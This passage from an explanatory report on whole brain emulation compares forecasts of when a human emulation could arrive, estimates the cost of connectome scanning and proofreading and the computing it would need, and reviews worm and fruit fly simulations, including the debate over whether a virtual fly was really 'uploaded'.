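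This is generous, because it counts the parts of the chip built for multiplying matrices, which *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* says a brain simulation can't use. Without them, a dollar spent on Nvidia's H100 buys about 2.6 × 10⁹ operations per second, and the date moves to about 2055. If the simulation needed one more level of detail, either date would be 17 years later.

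So the S-curve runs, with medians of 2059 and 2064, look about right on hardware, and the exponential median of 2115 looks too late. This typical run would be delayed until 2115 only if performance per dollar grew by just 10 to 14% a year from now on.

Hardware may matter less than Sandberg thought. The LessWrong memo estimates that even a fairly detailed emulation needs at most 10¹⁸ operations per second, about a ten-thousandth of the figure in the 2008 roadmap. Sandberg's billion-dollar limit on computing also looks low compared with the data centres companies now build for AI. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the largest known one has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s, which would cost about $39 billion at 2025 prices. If computing is this much easier to get, neuroscience becomes the most common bottleneck, and it is the requirement whose date Sandberg was least able to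 estimate.

His assumption about when scanning research would start also needs updating. Industrial scanning begins by 2026 in 40% of the model's runs. If it has not actually begun, which is a fair reading of a field still scattered across academic laboratories, the start date must fall between 2027 and 2044, and the average date for scanning moves from about 2041 to 2047.

### Schons's estimates

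Max Schons, who led the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, gave newer dates in a 2026 essay for Asimov Press. He thinks an accurate fruit fly emulation could arrive in three to eight years with about $100 million of investment. If that works, he expects the first convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about a billion dollars, and the first human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions.

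He calls these numbers optimistic. He says costs could easily be ten times higher, the mouse emulation could take ten years longer, and the human emulation could take 20 to 50 years longer. His range for a human emulation is therefore the late 2040s to the late 2090s, which includes Sandberg's median.

The two forecasts use different methods. Schons estimates each animal on the condition that the smaller one has succeeded, which follows the chain rule of probability, rather than estimating a separate date for each requirement and taking the latest. But he gives no probability for the first step. Someone who thinks a faithful fly emulation has a 60% chance of working should put the chance of a human emulation by the late 2040s well below 60%.

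A mouse emulation in the 2030s also depends on predicting brain function from structure, as Zanichelli and colleagues plan to do. The alternative, recording the activity of a whole mouse brain, may not be possible until late this century, if ever, according to *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (Schons, 2025). Schons calls predicting function from structure speculative and surprisingly underexplored. If it fails, mouse emulation could be delayed by half a century, and human emulation with it.

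Schons expects the first human models to combine data from many brains, which also complicates comparing his dates with Sandberg's. These models would not have any one person's memories or personality, so they would fall short of whole brain emulation. He regards copying a particular person as more speculative and gives no date for it.

### Surveys and forecasting sites

Neuroscientists expect emulation much later. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie surveyed 312 of them in 2024 for *What are memories made of?* (2025), most of whom had presented at a computational neuroscience conference. The researchers asked respondents for the years by which they were 10%, 50% and 90% confident that an emulation would exist.

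| Animal | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans* (a worm with about 300 neurons) | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

These are median answers. The human dates are approximate, because respondents chose from a list that jumped from 2095 to 2125 and from 2150 to 2200. Only 7% of the conference group replied, so the sample may be unrepresentative. The strict definition required behaviour indistinguishable from the original animal's, which may be why the typical respondent expects a worm later than Schons expects a fly.

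Still, the survey respondents, who judged the whole, gave a median for humans about 60 years later than that of Sandberg's model, which combined the parts. The psychology experiments described earlier might suggest the opposite, since people who judge a combination as a whole tend to rate it too likely. One likely reason for the gap is that Sandberg assumed the neuroscience would be solved, while the survey did not include that assumption. Respondents could answer "never", and their median estimate of the probability that a preserved brain would even in theory hold enough information for an emulation was 40%.

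None of these forecasts gives a date for engineered AI, so they can't show on their own which technology comes first. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 that covered both subjects and drew replies from 170 people in four groups. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that by 2040 machines would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. If engineered AI arrived in 2040, Sandberg's model would give emulation only about a 2% chance of arriving first.

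In the same survey, 46% of people attending AGI conferences selected emulation, compared with 0% of the most-cited AI authors. Overall, 29% selected it, the same share as evolutionary algorithms, and it was the only approach on which the groups differed significantly.

None of the top authors chose emulation, but only 29 replied, so the true figure could be as high as about 10%, which is still far below 46%. The conferences took place in Oxford, where Müller and Bostrom's institute had published the emulation roadmap, and this may have attracted people who already took emulation seriously. Respondents could also tick as many approaches as they liked, so a vote for emulation was not a prediction that it would come first.

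In October 2025, 434 forecasters on the forecasting site Metaculus gave emulation a 1% chance of being the first route to human-level digital intelligence (*Will human brain emulation be the first successful route*, 2016). On another question, 173 forecasters put the first full emulation in November 2073, with a range from 2042 to 2207 (*When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full?*, 2019). A smaller group expected an hour of the emulation's time to cost about $7,600, or about $15 million for a working year of 2,000 hours. At that price, the first emulation would be far from transformative even in 2073.

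The range of dates suggests that forecasters think emulation could arrive in the 2040s. They give it a 1% chance of being first only because they are nearly certain that engineered AI will arrive sooner. The 1% therefore mainly reflects their expectations about engineered AI, and someone who expected AI research to stall could accept the same dates for emulation and give it a much better chance of being first.

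## How close are brain scanning and computing power?

Those forecasts depend on guesses about scanning and computing power that we now have enough data to check. By late 2026, biologists had mapped every neuron in a fruit fly's nervous system, but the largest maps of mouse and human brain tissue covered only about a cubic millimetre. AI companies own computers with enough memory to hold a simplified model of a whole human brain.

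### How a scan becomes a wiring diagram

Synapses are 200 to 800 nanometres wide, and the fibres that lead to them can be much thinner. To trace them, researchers want each voxel (the three-dimensional equivalent of a pixel) to be about 10 to 20 nanometres across. An ordinary light microscope can't distinguish points closer together than about 250 nanometres, so nearly all existing connectomes come from electron microscopes.

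Technicians first stain the tissue with heavy metals, which make cell membranes stand out. A transmission electron microscope sends a beam through a very thin slice and records the electrons that pass through. A scanning electron microscope can instead image the surface of a block, and a diamond knife or an ion beam then removes a thin layer to expose the next surface. The fastest machines Zanichelli and colleagues describe use 91 beams at once. They can record 3.6 billion voxels a second in bursts, but average only 100 to 200 million once downtime and sample changes are included.

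Expansion microscopy enlarges brain tissue so that a light microscope can make out its fine structure. Technicians embed the tissue in a gel that swells in water and pulls its parts away from one another. In 2025 a method called LICONN used this to trace neurons in mouse cortex with a standard light microscope. It imaged about 0.001 cubic millimetres in six and a half hours. At that speed, one microscope would need about 370 years to image a mouse brain, compared with about 80 years for one 91-beam electron microscope. But light microscopes are far cheaper, and expanded tissue can carry coloured labels that show which proteins are at each synapse. This molecular detail matters for building a model, and electron microscopes reveal little of it.

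The next step, segmentation, is to work out which voxels belong to the same cell. One widely used program, the flood-filling network, starts from a point inside a neuron and spreads outwards until it has filled the cell. It can make split errors, where it breaks one neuron into several pieces, and merge errors, where it joins different neurons. Even rare errors matter, because an axon (a neuron's output fibre) one millimetre long passes through 50,000 images spaced 20 nanometres apart.

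People find and fix these errors by hand, which is called *proofreading*. According to Schons's essay for Asimov Press, this takes 20 to 30 minutes for a fruit fly neuron and can take 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron, which is much larger and has more branches.

### From the worm to the fly

In 1986, John White, Sydney Brenner and colleagues published the first connectome, covering the roughly 300 neurons of the worm *C. elegans*. In a project that took 15 years, they traced the neurons with coloured pens on printed images and combined data from several worms into one map.

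The next big steps came decades later, with the help of AI. In 2020, a team from Google and the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia mapped half of a female fruit fly's brain, containing 25,000 neurons. In October 2024, the FlyWire project published a map of a female fly's whole brain, with 139,255 neurons.

The current record is a map of the complete central nervous system of a male fruit fly, which Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2026) published in September in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*. It has about 166,700 neurons, according to MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*, and 125 million connections, according to Januszewski and Jain's *A connectomics milestone* (2026). The map includes the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, so researchers can follow signals all the way from the eyes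 to the legs. A preprint, *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (2025), had already described the map in October 2025.

Reconstructing the male fly's connectome took 44 person-years of work. When the fly project began, Gerry Rubin, Janelia's director, estimated that tracing every connection by hand would take 250 people two decades, or 5,000 person-years, as quoted in Slashdot's *Google Scientists Unveil the Biggest, Most Detailed Map of the Fly Brain*. If he was right, software cut the human work by a factor of more than 100.

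The work could probably have taken fewer than 44 years. In *Autoproof*, Huang, Katz and colleagues (2025) trained a model on corrections that people had already made. They found that it could deliver 90% of the value of one proofreading step on the male fly at 20% of the cost. It also automatically attached 200,000 loose fragments to neurons, which would have taken a person four years. But this raised the share of connections assigned to proofread neurons by only 1.3 percentage points.

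| Animal | Neurons | Progress on mapping at synaptic resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Worm | 300 | About ten connectomes |
| Fruit fly | 166,700 (male, with nerve cord) | Complete for both sexes |
| Larval zebrafish | Over 70,000 | Several whole brains imaged; proofreading under way |
| Mouse | 70 million | 1 mm³ of cortex, 0.2% of the brain; about 2% of its neurons proofread by 2025 |
| Human | 86 billion | 1 mm³ of cortex, about a millionth of the brain; 104 of 16,000 cells proofread at release |

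The zebrafish will probably be the first vertebrate with a complete proofread connectome. Januszewski and Jain's team has also released a preliminary dataset that combines brain activity and structure from the same fish. Researchers need such paired data to learn to predict function from structure.

The cubic millimetre of mouse cortex contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. In 2023, the US National Institutes of Health launched a programme to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028, and to build the infrastructure for a complete mouse connectome by 2033.

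The images of the human sample, which came from a patient who had surgery for epilepsy, take up 1.4 petabytes (1.4 million gigabytes). An international group called SYNAPSE plans to scan a whole human brain with X-rays. It has reached a speed of one cubic millimetre a minute, fast enough to finish in a little over two years, but the planned resolution of 300 nanometres would be too coarse to show individual synapses.

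### What would a mouse connectome cost?

The first worm connectome cost about $16,500 per neuron in 2025 dollars, or around $5 million in total. Recent zebrafish projects cost about $100 per neuron. Mouse neurons are more expensive because proofreading takes much longer. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that proofreading the local branches of one large cortical neuron costs about $400, assuming 40 hours of work at $10 an hour. Such neurons are among the hardest to trace, so the average cost per neuron should be lower.

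*Scaling up connectomics*, published in 2023 by the health research charity Wellcome, gives the best-known estimate for mapping a whole mouse brain. It concludes that proofreading might take about 100,000 person-years with the technology of the time. Schons reports Wellcome's costs as $200–300 million for imaging and $7–21 billion for proofreading. A version adapted by E11 Bio (2024), a nonprofit that develops brain-mapping methods, adds about $800 million for alignment and segmentation. Proofreading is therefore roughly nine tenths of the total.

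The proofreading figure depends heavily on wages. A total of $7–21 billion for 100,000 person-years works out to $70,000 to $210,000 per person-year. At $10 an hour, the same work would cost about $2 billion. This may be why Zanichelli and colleagues cite the Wellcome report for a much lower figure, "upwards of $1 billion".

In April 2025, The New York Times (2025) reported that charting a whole mouse brain would take decades or centuries with current methods. The following month, Google released PATHFINDER, an AI system for tracing neurons. It proposes many ways to join neuron fragments, and a neural network trained on thousands of verified neurons scores how much each result looks like a real neuron. Its developers reported that it made proofreading 84 times faster on high-quality images.

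If that holds for a whole mouse brain, Wellcome's estimate of 100,000 person-years falls to about 1,200. Schons gives PATHFINDER's speed as 67,200 cubic micrometres an hour. If that means an hour of human work, proofreading a mouse brain, which is about 5 × 10¹¹ cubic micrometres, would take 7.4 million hours, or about 3,700 person-years. At the wages implied by Wellcome's estimate, the cost would be between $80 million and $780 million. Proofreading would cost about as much as imaging, or a few times more, instead of tens of times more.

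No one has yet tested this on a whole mouse brain. Missing or damaged sections cause many of the errors that people have to fix, and a large scan will probably have more such sections than a small, high-quality sample. Januszewski and Jain report that training on synthetic neurons has since made PATHFINDER faster and more accurate, but that verifying and annotating a fly brain still takes years of human effort.

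Schons thinks a mouse connectome could now be completed in about five years for $100 million, though elsewhere in his essay he estimates that the first one would cost in the low hundreds of millions. He is counting on expansion microscopy, protein barcodes and PATHFINDER. E11 Bio is developing the barcodes, in which each neuron makes its own combination of proteins so that software can match pieces of the same cell even across a gap. Viruses carry the necessary genes into the brain, but a leading virus for injection into the blood reaches only 5 to 20% of brain cells. Only living neurons can make the proteins, so anyone who wanted their brain scanned this way would need gene therapy first.

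### From a mouse brain to a human one

The time needed for imaging depends mainly on volume. Assume voxels 10 nanometres across, electron microscopes that average 200 million voxels a second, and no time lost to failed sections:

- A mouse brain of 500 mm³ contains 5 × 10¹⁷ voxels. One microscope records about 6.3 × 10¹⁵ a year, so the scan takes 79 machine-years, or 20 machines for four years.
- A human brain of 1.2 million mm³ is 2,400 times larger, so the scan takes about 190,000 machine-years, or 19,000 machines for ten years.

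Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate that a ten-year scan would take 30,000 microscopes, which implies that each would average about 130 million voxels a second. Multiplying Wellcome's imaging cost by 2,400 gives $480–720 billion. Buying thousands of identical machines would probably lower the price of each, but a human brain is harder to prepare. Laboratories cut brains into slabs about a millimetre thick before making finer sections, and bigger brains are harder to cut cleanly.

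Schons estimates that the first human connectome would cost about $100 billion, which is 1,000 times his estimate for a mouse. That multiplier is close to the ratio of neurons, about 1,200, but imaging costs depend on volume, and a human brain has about 2,400 times the volume of a mouse brain. Multiplying even his lowest mouse estimate by 2,400 gives $240 billion. His budget of tens of billions of dollars for the first human emulation therefore assumes that scanning will get much cheaper.

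Proofreading is a bigger problem. If the work grows in proportion to the number of neurons, PATHFINDER's 1,200 to 3,700 person-years for a mouse brain become 1.5 to 4.6 million person-years for a human brain. At today's zebrafish price of $100 per neuron, a human connectome would cost $8.6 trillion. The cost trend in *State of Brain Emulation 2025* points to about $1 per neuron by 2030, which would cut the total to $86 billion. Reaching that price in a human brain would require software that makes almost no errors, or barcodes that work in nearly every cell.

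Storage is less of an obstacle. At two bytes per voxel, the raw images of a human brain would fill about 2.4 zettabytes, or 15% of the world's estimated digital storage in 2025. But compression can already shrink such images 128-fold without harming the reconstruction. That would leave about 19 exabytes (19 billion gigabytes), which a few large data centres could store.

### How much computing a human brain needs

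Nobody knows how much detail an emulation requires, so any estimate of computing power has to assume a model. Zanichelli and colleagues use two as reference points. In the simpler model, each neuron adds up its inputs, gradually leaks charge and fires when it reaches a threshold. Each synapse passes on a pulse of fixed shape. The more detailed model divides each neuron into five compartments with their own ion channels, and its synapses become temporarily stronger or weaker with use. Neither model includes long-term plasticity, which it would need to form lasting memories.

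For a mouse, they estimate 0.3 to 4 million operations a second and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory per neuron. Applying these figures to 86 billion human neurons gives between 3 × 10¹⁶ and 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, and 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes of memory. Schons estimates a similar amount of memory, 1 to 3 petabytes, but about 10¹⁹ operations a second.

The way the software handles synapses could explain most of the difference. A human brain has at least 100 trillion synapses. A *time-based* simulation typically updates each of them every tenth of a millisecond, or 10¹⁸ updates a second in total. If each update takes ten operations, that comes to 10¹⁹ operations a second, the same as Schons's figure. An *event-driven* simulation updates a synapse only when a signal arrives. If the average neuron fires once a second, the number of synapse updates falls by a factor of 10,000. The total saving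 is smaller, because the neurons may still need constant updating.

Even 10¹⁹ operations a second is well within reach of AI companies. Colossus, a cluster that xAI built in 2024 with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, has a theoretical peak of about 10²⁰. The largest known data centre has about 15 times that capacity. A brain simulation may be unable to use the chips' matrix-multiplying circuits, but without them the largest data centre can still do about 10²⁰ operations a second, ten times what Schons's estimate requires.

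### Why memory and links are the limit

A brain simulation does little arithmetic on each number it stores. To update a synapse, a chip has to fetch the synapse's state from memory, perform a few operations and write the result back, so it spends most of its time moving data.

An H100, for example, has 80 gigabytes of memory and can read about 3.35 terabytes a second, so reading it all once takes about 24 milliseconds. A time-based simulation running at the speed of a real brain would have to do this every tenth of a millisecond, 240 times faster than the chip can. About 20,000 H100s could hold a 1.3-petabyte model, but it would run around 200 times slower than a brain. To run in real time, the model would need about four million chips, because each could hold only a third of a gigabyte of it. That is more than twice the capacity of the largest known data centre, although that data centre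 can do more than enough arithmetic for the simulation.

The LessWrong memo's estimate of at most 40,000 H100s is therefore plausible only if the model is much smaller or the software avoids most of this reading.

Chips also have to send one another data about which neurons have fired. In a brain, signals travel short distances along fibres that all work at once, but in a cluster they share a limited number of cables, and chips often sit idle until messages arrive.

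Both problems have grown because chipmakers have improved arithmetic speed faster than memory or the links between chips. Every two years for about two decades, peak arithmetic speed tripled, while memory speed rose 60% and link speed 40%. El Capitan, an American supercomputer completed in 2024, does about 42,000 times as much arithmetic per second as Japan's Earth Simulator did in 2004, but has only 540 times as much memory.

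Event-driven software would help with both, since most synapses are inactive at any moment. Some *neuromorphic* computers, whose chips imitate the way neurons signal, already work this way. One of them, Intel's Hala Point, can run 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. About 75 such machines would have enough neurons for a human brain, but providing 100 trillion synapses would take nearly 800. Event-driven methods lose much of their advantage when many neurons fire at once, and they are hard to apply to detailed neuron models, whose voltages change continuously.

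### The largest simulations so far

In the largest simulation that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, Lu and colleagues at Fudan University in China modelled all 86 billion neurons of a human brain on 14,012 graphics chips. The simulation covered about five minutes of brain activity and ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time, depending on how often the neurons fired.

The model used simple neurons with an average of about 600 synapses each, a tenth to a fifth of the real number. Its wiring came from brain scans with voxels three millimetres wide, which showed roughly how strongly regions are connected but not which neurons connect to which. The team tuned the model until its activity resembled a person's fMRI scans, which measure blood flow as a sign of brain activity. The simulated and real signals had a correlation of 0.75 across the cortex. That is a reasonable match for averages over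 huge numbers of neurons, but very different connections between individual neurons could produce the same averages.

Earlier, Yamazaki and colleagues simulated 68 billion neurons of the human cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps control movement. They used 82,944 processors of Japan's K computer, and the simulation ran 578 times slower than real time. They also used simple model neurons, and drew the connections at random from statistical patterns in anatomical studies. The simulated neurons fired realistically during a reflex that moves the eyes to follow a moving scene.

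These projects show that a computer can handle a human-scale number of neurons. They don't show that anyone can emulate a human brain, because neither project had a real connectome to run.

### What money could buy now

A rich buyer could get the computing power for a simplified human-scale model today. The 20,000 H100s needed would cost roughly $520 million at about $26,000 each, and AI companies already own many times that number of chips. The model would run far slower than a person, so it would be useful for research but not as a worker. Running it in real time would take better software or chips designed for the purpose, and prototypes of both exist. The computing power for a model with far more biological detail could still be out of reach.

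Scanning a human brain still requires new technology. Even a project with $700 billion for microscopes would have no proven way to section or expand an entire human brain at this resolution, and it would need millions of person-years of proofreading. A mouse connectome is much closer to needing only money, provided that PATHFINDER or barcoding works as well on a whole brain as on small samples.

In Sandberg's 2014 model, scanning was rarely the bottleneck, but its forecasts now look too pessimistic for computing and too optimistic for scanning. If the simplified brain models are detailed enough, scanning is now much more likely than computing power to delay a human emulation.

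## Does a complete wiring diagram give a working brain model?

Even with a perfect scan and a fast enough computer, emulation needs accurate models of cells and synapses. The worm *C. elegans* is the best test of how much this matters. Biologists have had its wiring diagram since 1986, and an ordinary computer is powerful enough to simulate its 300 or so neurons. Yet forty years later, nobody has emulated it. The main obstacle must be the models, or the data researchers need to fit them.

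A real worm follows smells and temperatures, searches for food, sleeps, and learns which smells go with food or harm. Simulated worms can crawl and head towards food, but none can do all the rest.

The wiring diagram might be part of the problem, because the 1986 map combined several animals, and even worms of the same age and sex can differ in 40 to 50% of their synaptic connections. But researchers now have maps of individual worms, and these haven't led to an emulation either.

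### What the wiring diagram leaves out

The number of synapses between two neurons roughly indicates how strongly one affects the other, but the real strength also depends on receptor proteins that electron microscopes don't reveal. The images also don't directly show whether a synapse excites or inhibits the next neuron. For the fly, software predicts each neuron's chemical transmitter from the images, and modellers use that prediction to infer which effect its synapses have.

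Some of the predicted transmitters are wrong. In a real fly, a large neuron called APL inhibits the Kenyon cells, which represent smells. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues, 2026) simulates a female fly's nervous system using predicted transmitters. The software misidentified APL's transmitter, so the simulated APL excites the Kenyon cells.

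A connectome also reveals little about ion channels, the proteins that let electric charge in and out of a neuron. These channels determine whether a neuron fires spikes, and how readily. Most worm neurons seem to use smoothly varying voltages instead. Researchers have measured only a few of the worm's channels directly. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began simulating the worm in 2011, had to estimate the rest from similar channels in other species.

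Many maps miss gap junctions, which pass electrical current directly from one neuron to another. A fly's emergency take-off depends on them. A neuron called the giant fibre triggers a motor neuron for the jump, but the two share only 13 ordinary synapses, about 0.5% of the motor neuron's input. In Minnick and colleagues' simulation, the signal didn't get through. When they added an electrical connection equivalent to 104 synapses on each side, the motor neuron began to respond, and at 208 it fired once for every giant fibre spike.

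Neurons also release *neuromodulators*, chemicals that can spread beyond the synapse and change how other neurons behave. The worm has over 300 neuropeptides, one family of these chemicals, and biologists have identified 461 peptide-receptor pairs. Some take hours to act, but others act within seconds. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, no simulation of the worm includes them. The importance of glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, is also poorly understood.

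In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) activated neurons in the worm's head with light and measured how the others responded, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals differed from what models based on anatomy predicted. Experiments with mutant worms showed that part of the reason was signalling outside synapses, which a wiring diagram can't show.

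### Why watching a brain is not enough

Adjusting a model until its activity matches recordings from a living brain may not solve this problem, because recordings made without interfering with the brain often fit many different models equally well.

Suppose neuron C adds up signals from neurons A and B:

c = wA × a + wB × b

Here a, b and c are the neurons' activity levels, and wA and wB are the strengths of the two connections. If A and B always rise and fall together, then a = b and c = (wA + wB) × a, so we can learn only the sum of the two strengths from recordings. If that sum is 1, both connections might have a strength of 0.5, or A's connection might have a strength of 2 and B's a strength of −1, which would make B inhibitory. Both models match every recording but make different predictions when A is active without B.

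Researchers can find out which is right by activating A alone. They can do this with *optogenetics*, which involves giving neurons a light-sensitive protein so that a flash of light switches them on or off. If C's activity changes by twice as much as A's, wA is 2. But in a real nervous system, many neurons are active together, and some of their inputs come from cells that nobody is recording. Even in the worm, the best recordings cover only about half the neurons.

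Zanichelli and colleagues describe how Simeon and colleagues pooled passive recordings from 284 worms and trained artificial neural networks to predict what the worms' neurons would do next. The predictions stayed accurate for about 20 seconds at most. Each doubling of the data reduced the error by a factor of about 1.57. At that rate, predicting two minutes ahead would take about 30 times as much data, or recordings from roughly 8,400 worms, and the networks would still be simulations rather than emulations.

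Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that a shortage of data limits models more than hardware or algorithms do. They especially want recordings and wiring from the same animal, and experiments that perturb neurons. Biologists have had the worm's preserved tissue for decades, yet modelers still lack the data they need. This is evidence against Sandberg and Bostrom's hope that preserved tissue, with some separate experiments on neurons, would provide most of what emulation needs.

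### BAAIWorm

The most complete worm simulation that Zanichelli and colleagues describe is BAAIWorm, which a team led by Lei Ma published in December 2024. It connects a detailed neural network to a simulated 96-muscle body that moves through fluid. The worm senses a food gradient, its neurons drive its muscles, and its movement changes what it senses next. In OpenWorm's simulation, the neurons could move the body but received no feedback from it.

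BAAIWorm divides each neuron into compartments less than two micrometres long and models 14 types of ion channel. The team checked five neurons against direct electrical recordings and estimated the others from neurons with similar functions. An optimisation program then set the synapses' properties so that the network's activity would match recordings from real worms. The program could make a synapse excitatory or inhibitory without strictly following what biologists know about its transmitter.

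The simulated worm zigzags towards food as a real one does, and moves forward less well if the team removes its synapses or gap junctions. Its brain activity matches recordings from real worms less closely. When the team compared the correlations between pairs of neurons in the model and in real worms, the mean squared error was 0.076, or a typical error of about 0.28 on a scale from −1 to 1. Because these correlations come from passive recordings, even a perfect match would not show that the individual synapses were right.

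The model also includes fewer of the worm's neurons than its publicity suggests. The National Biomedical Imaging Center's *Lei Ma's Team Develops a Data-Driven Integrative Model of C. elegans* describes it as simulating all 302 neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues count 136 in the model, and list the full network and other behaviours as future work.

### A fly brain with one adjustable number

BAAIWorm uses detailed neurons and fits many of their properties. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, took the opposite approach. They simulated about 127,400 neurons of a fruit fly's brain, all identical except for their connections and transmitters. Each neuron has a voltage v, which changes according to

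dv/dt = (g − (v − Vrest)) / T

Vrest is the resting voltage, −52 millivolts, and T is 20 milliseconds. The input g comes from other neurons and fades within a few milliseconds. If v reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires and its voltage resets. For each synapse onto another neuron, a spike raises that neuron's g by 0.275 millivolts, or lowers it by the same amount if the firing neuron is inhibitory. The team could adjust only the 0.275 figure and took the other values from earlier studies.

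They tested the model on feeding and on cleaning the antennae, two behaviours that biologists had already studied closely. When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, the tube it eats with. In the model, activating the sugar-sensing neurons always activated MN9, a motor neuron that lifts the proboscis. When the team shuffled the strengths of the connections, MN9 became active in only one of 100 simulations.

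Of 164 predictions that the team could check by experiment, 91% were correct. But most of the predictions came from a single screen of 106 cell types, in which the team activated each type with light to see whether the fly extended its proboscis. Only 14 types made it do so, so predicting "no" every time would have been right 87% of the time. The model was right 95% of the time and, more impressively, found 10 of the 14 with one false alarm. Outside the screen, 84% of its predictions were correct.

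Some of those predictions were surprising. Biologists had thought that the taste neurons called Ir94e made food attractive. The model predicted that they would suppress feeding, but not enough to stop a fly from eating something very sweet, and experiments confirmed both parts. This is good evidence that wiring and predicted transmitters alone can explain a lot about short reactions to a stimulus.

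The mistakes mostly involved things the model leaves out. Its neurons are silent until something excites them, so inhibiting a silent neuron has no effect. This probably explains why the model missed Phantom, an inhibitory cell type that makes a real fly extend its proboscis. It also missed Usnea, a cell type that real flies need for normal feeding. When the team blocked an enzyme that Usnea cells need to make neuropeptides, the flies behaved as if those cells were switched off, so Usnea probably works through neuropeptides, which the model doesn't include.

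### The Eon fly

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company where Shiu is head of engineering, released a video of a virtual fly that walks to food, stops to clean its antennae and then eats. The company announced that it had "uploaded" a fly. Its technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more cautious, describing a combination of existing models, only some of which come from the connectome.

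| Part of the virtual fly | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Brain | Shiu and colleagues' model, built from the connectome |
| Vision | A separate model, built from the connectome and trained on a visual task |
| Links between brain and body | Largely set by hand, using known roles of neurons |
| Leg movements | Existing controllers trained to imitate real flies |
| Body | A published model with 87 joints, based on an X-ray scan |
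| Learning, hunger and other internal states | Largely missing |

The brain model and virtual body exchange information every 15 milliseconds. Sugar or dust in the virtual world activates the matching sensory neurons, and the model calculates the brain's response. The software then reads a few of the more than 1,000 descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the body. One neuron type sets the fly's speed, for example, and two others steer it. Trained controllers turn these commands into leg movements. Eon compares this to predicting where a car will go from its steering wheel and pedals, without simulating the engine. The company calls the visual activity shown in the video somewhat "decorative" because it has little effect on what the fly does.

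The video reveals little about the brain model because the controllers can already produce fly-like movements. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* argues that a short script telling the fly to groom when dusty and eat when it finds sugar would look much the same. Srinivas Turaga, a neuroscientist at the Janelia Research Campus, told The Transmitter in *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that a random network connected to this body in the same way might also produce a walking fly.

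In *The digital sphinx*, Bing Wen Brunton of the University of Washington and her colleagues demonstrated the problem with a deliberately absurd model. They connected a simulation of the worm's nervous system to a virtual fly body and trained another network to translate the worm's motor signals into movements of the fly's legs. The fly walked even though worms have no legs. Realistic walking is therefore no evidence that the simulated brain is realistic if the model has had enough training.

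Shiu largely accepts the criticism. He told The Transmitter that the model is "not a full blown copy of a fly" and that he prefers to call it a digital twin or an embodied model. According to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*, Kenneth Hayworth, president of the Brain Preservation Foundation and an adviser to Eon, had advised the company not to announce an upload without very good evidence. In *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, Carboncopies calls for the field to agree on what would count as success. Similar demonstrations have continued. In September, after videos of virtual flies playing computer games spread online, Mineault (2026) found in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that most of the demonstrations whose code he could check didn't complete the loop from sensation to movement.

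### Does the wiring do any of the work?

Benjamin Cowley of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory suggested testing whether a randomly connected network could produce the same behaviour. In October 2026, Minnick and colleagues reported such a test. Their simulation has 172,433 neurons, covers the nerve cord as well as the brain, and uses Shiu and colleagues' neuron settings. They ran it in the same virtual body, without training the neural network. Fixed rules convert smells and approaching objects into sensory signals, and convert leg motor neuron activity into steps.

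Twenty simulated flies searched nine arenas containing a total of 32 sources of smell, many behind walls. With the real wiring, they reached 95% of the sources. When the team rewired the network at random, keeping each neuron's number of connections and their signs, the flies reached 18%. A random walk at the same speed reached 7%. When the team replayed the original leg commands with the senses switched off, the flies reached 2%. So the measured wiring contributes a great deal to finding food, and the flies also need to sense their surroundings as they move.

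Individual pathways did less well. The team tested 15 whose role in real flies is known, and only seven passed the criteria set in advance. A pathway could also pass and still produce the wrong behaviour. Activating the neuron DNa02 turns a real fly towards the neuron's side. In the simulation, activating it increased the drive to the legs on that side, as the criterion required, but this turned the virtual fly the other way.

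### Running for seconds and learning for days

Most of these models have fixed connections. They can respond to a taste or steer towards food, but nothing that happens to them leaves a lasting change. Real brains change all the time through *plasticity*, in which synapses grow stronger or weaker and some appear or disappear. Without plasticity, an emulated person might hold a short conversation but couldn't remember it the next day or learn a new job, which would fall well short of transformative capability.

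Minnick and colleagues added one form of learning. In real flies, dopamine weakens certain synapses leading out of the Kenyon cells, which teaches the fly to avoid a smell. The connectome shows where those synapses are but not how they change, so the team took the rule for those changes from earlier experiments.

At first the simulated fly couldn't learn about one smell without learning the same thing about another. In a real fly, a smell activates 5 to 10% of the Kenyon cells. In the simulation every smell activated about 68%, and the activity continued after the smell had gone. The team reduced the output of one class of neurons to 15% of its original strength, which brought the typical figure down to about 7%. After that, training on one smell affected an unrelated smell only 13 to 28% as much. One badly wrong synaptic strength had spoiled the learning, and the wiring diagram didn't show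 the error.

Plasticity is the least understood part of the problem, partly because a connectome records the brain at a single moment. It can show the result of learning but not the rule that produced it. To work out the rule, researchers need to watch synapses change and know what caused each change. But most recordings of whole small brains last minutes or hours. In every species that Zanichelli and colleagues cover, even the longest recordings last less than a hundredth of the animal's life.

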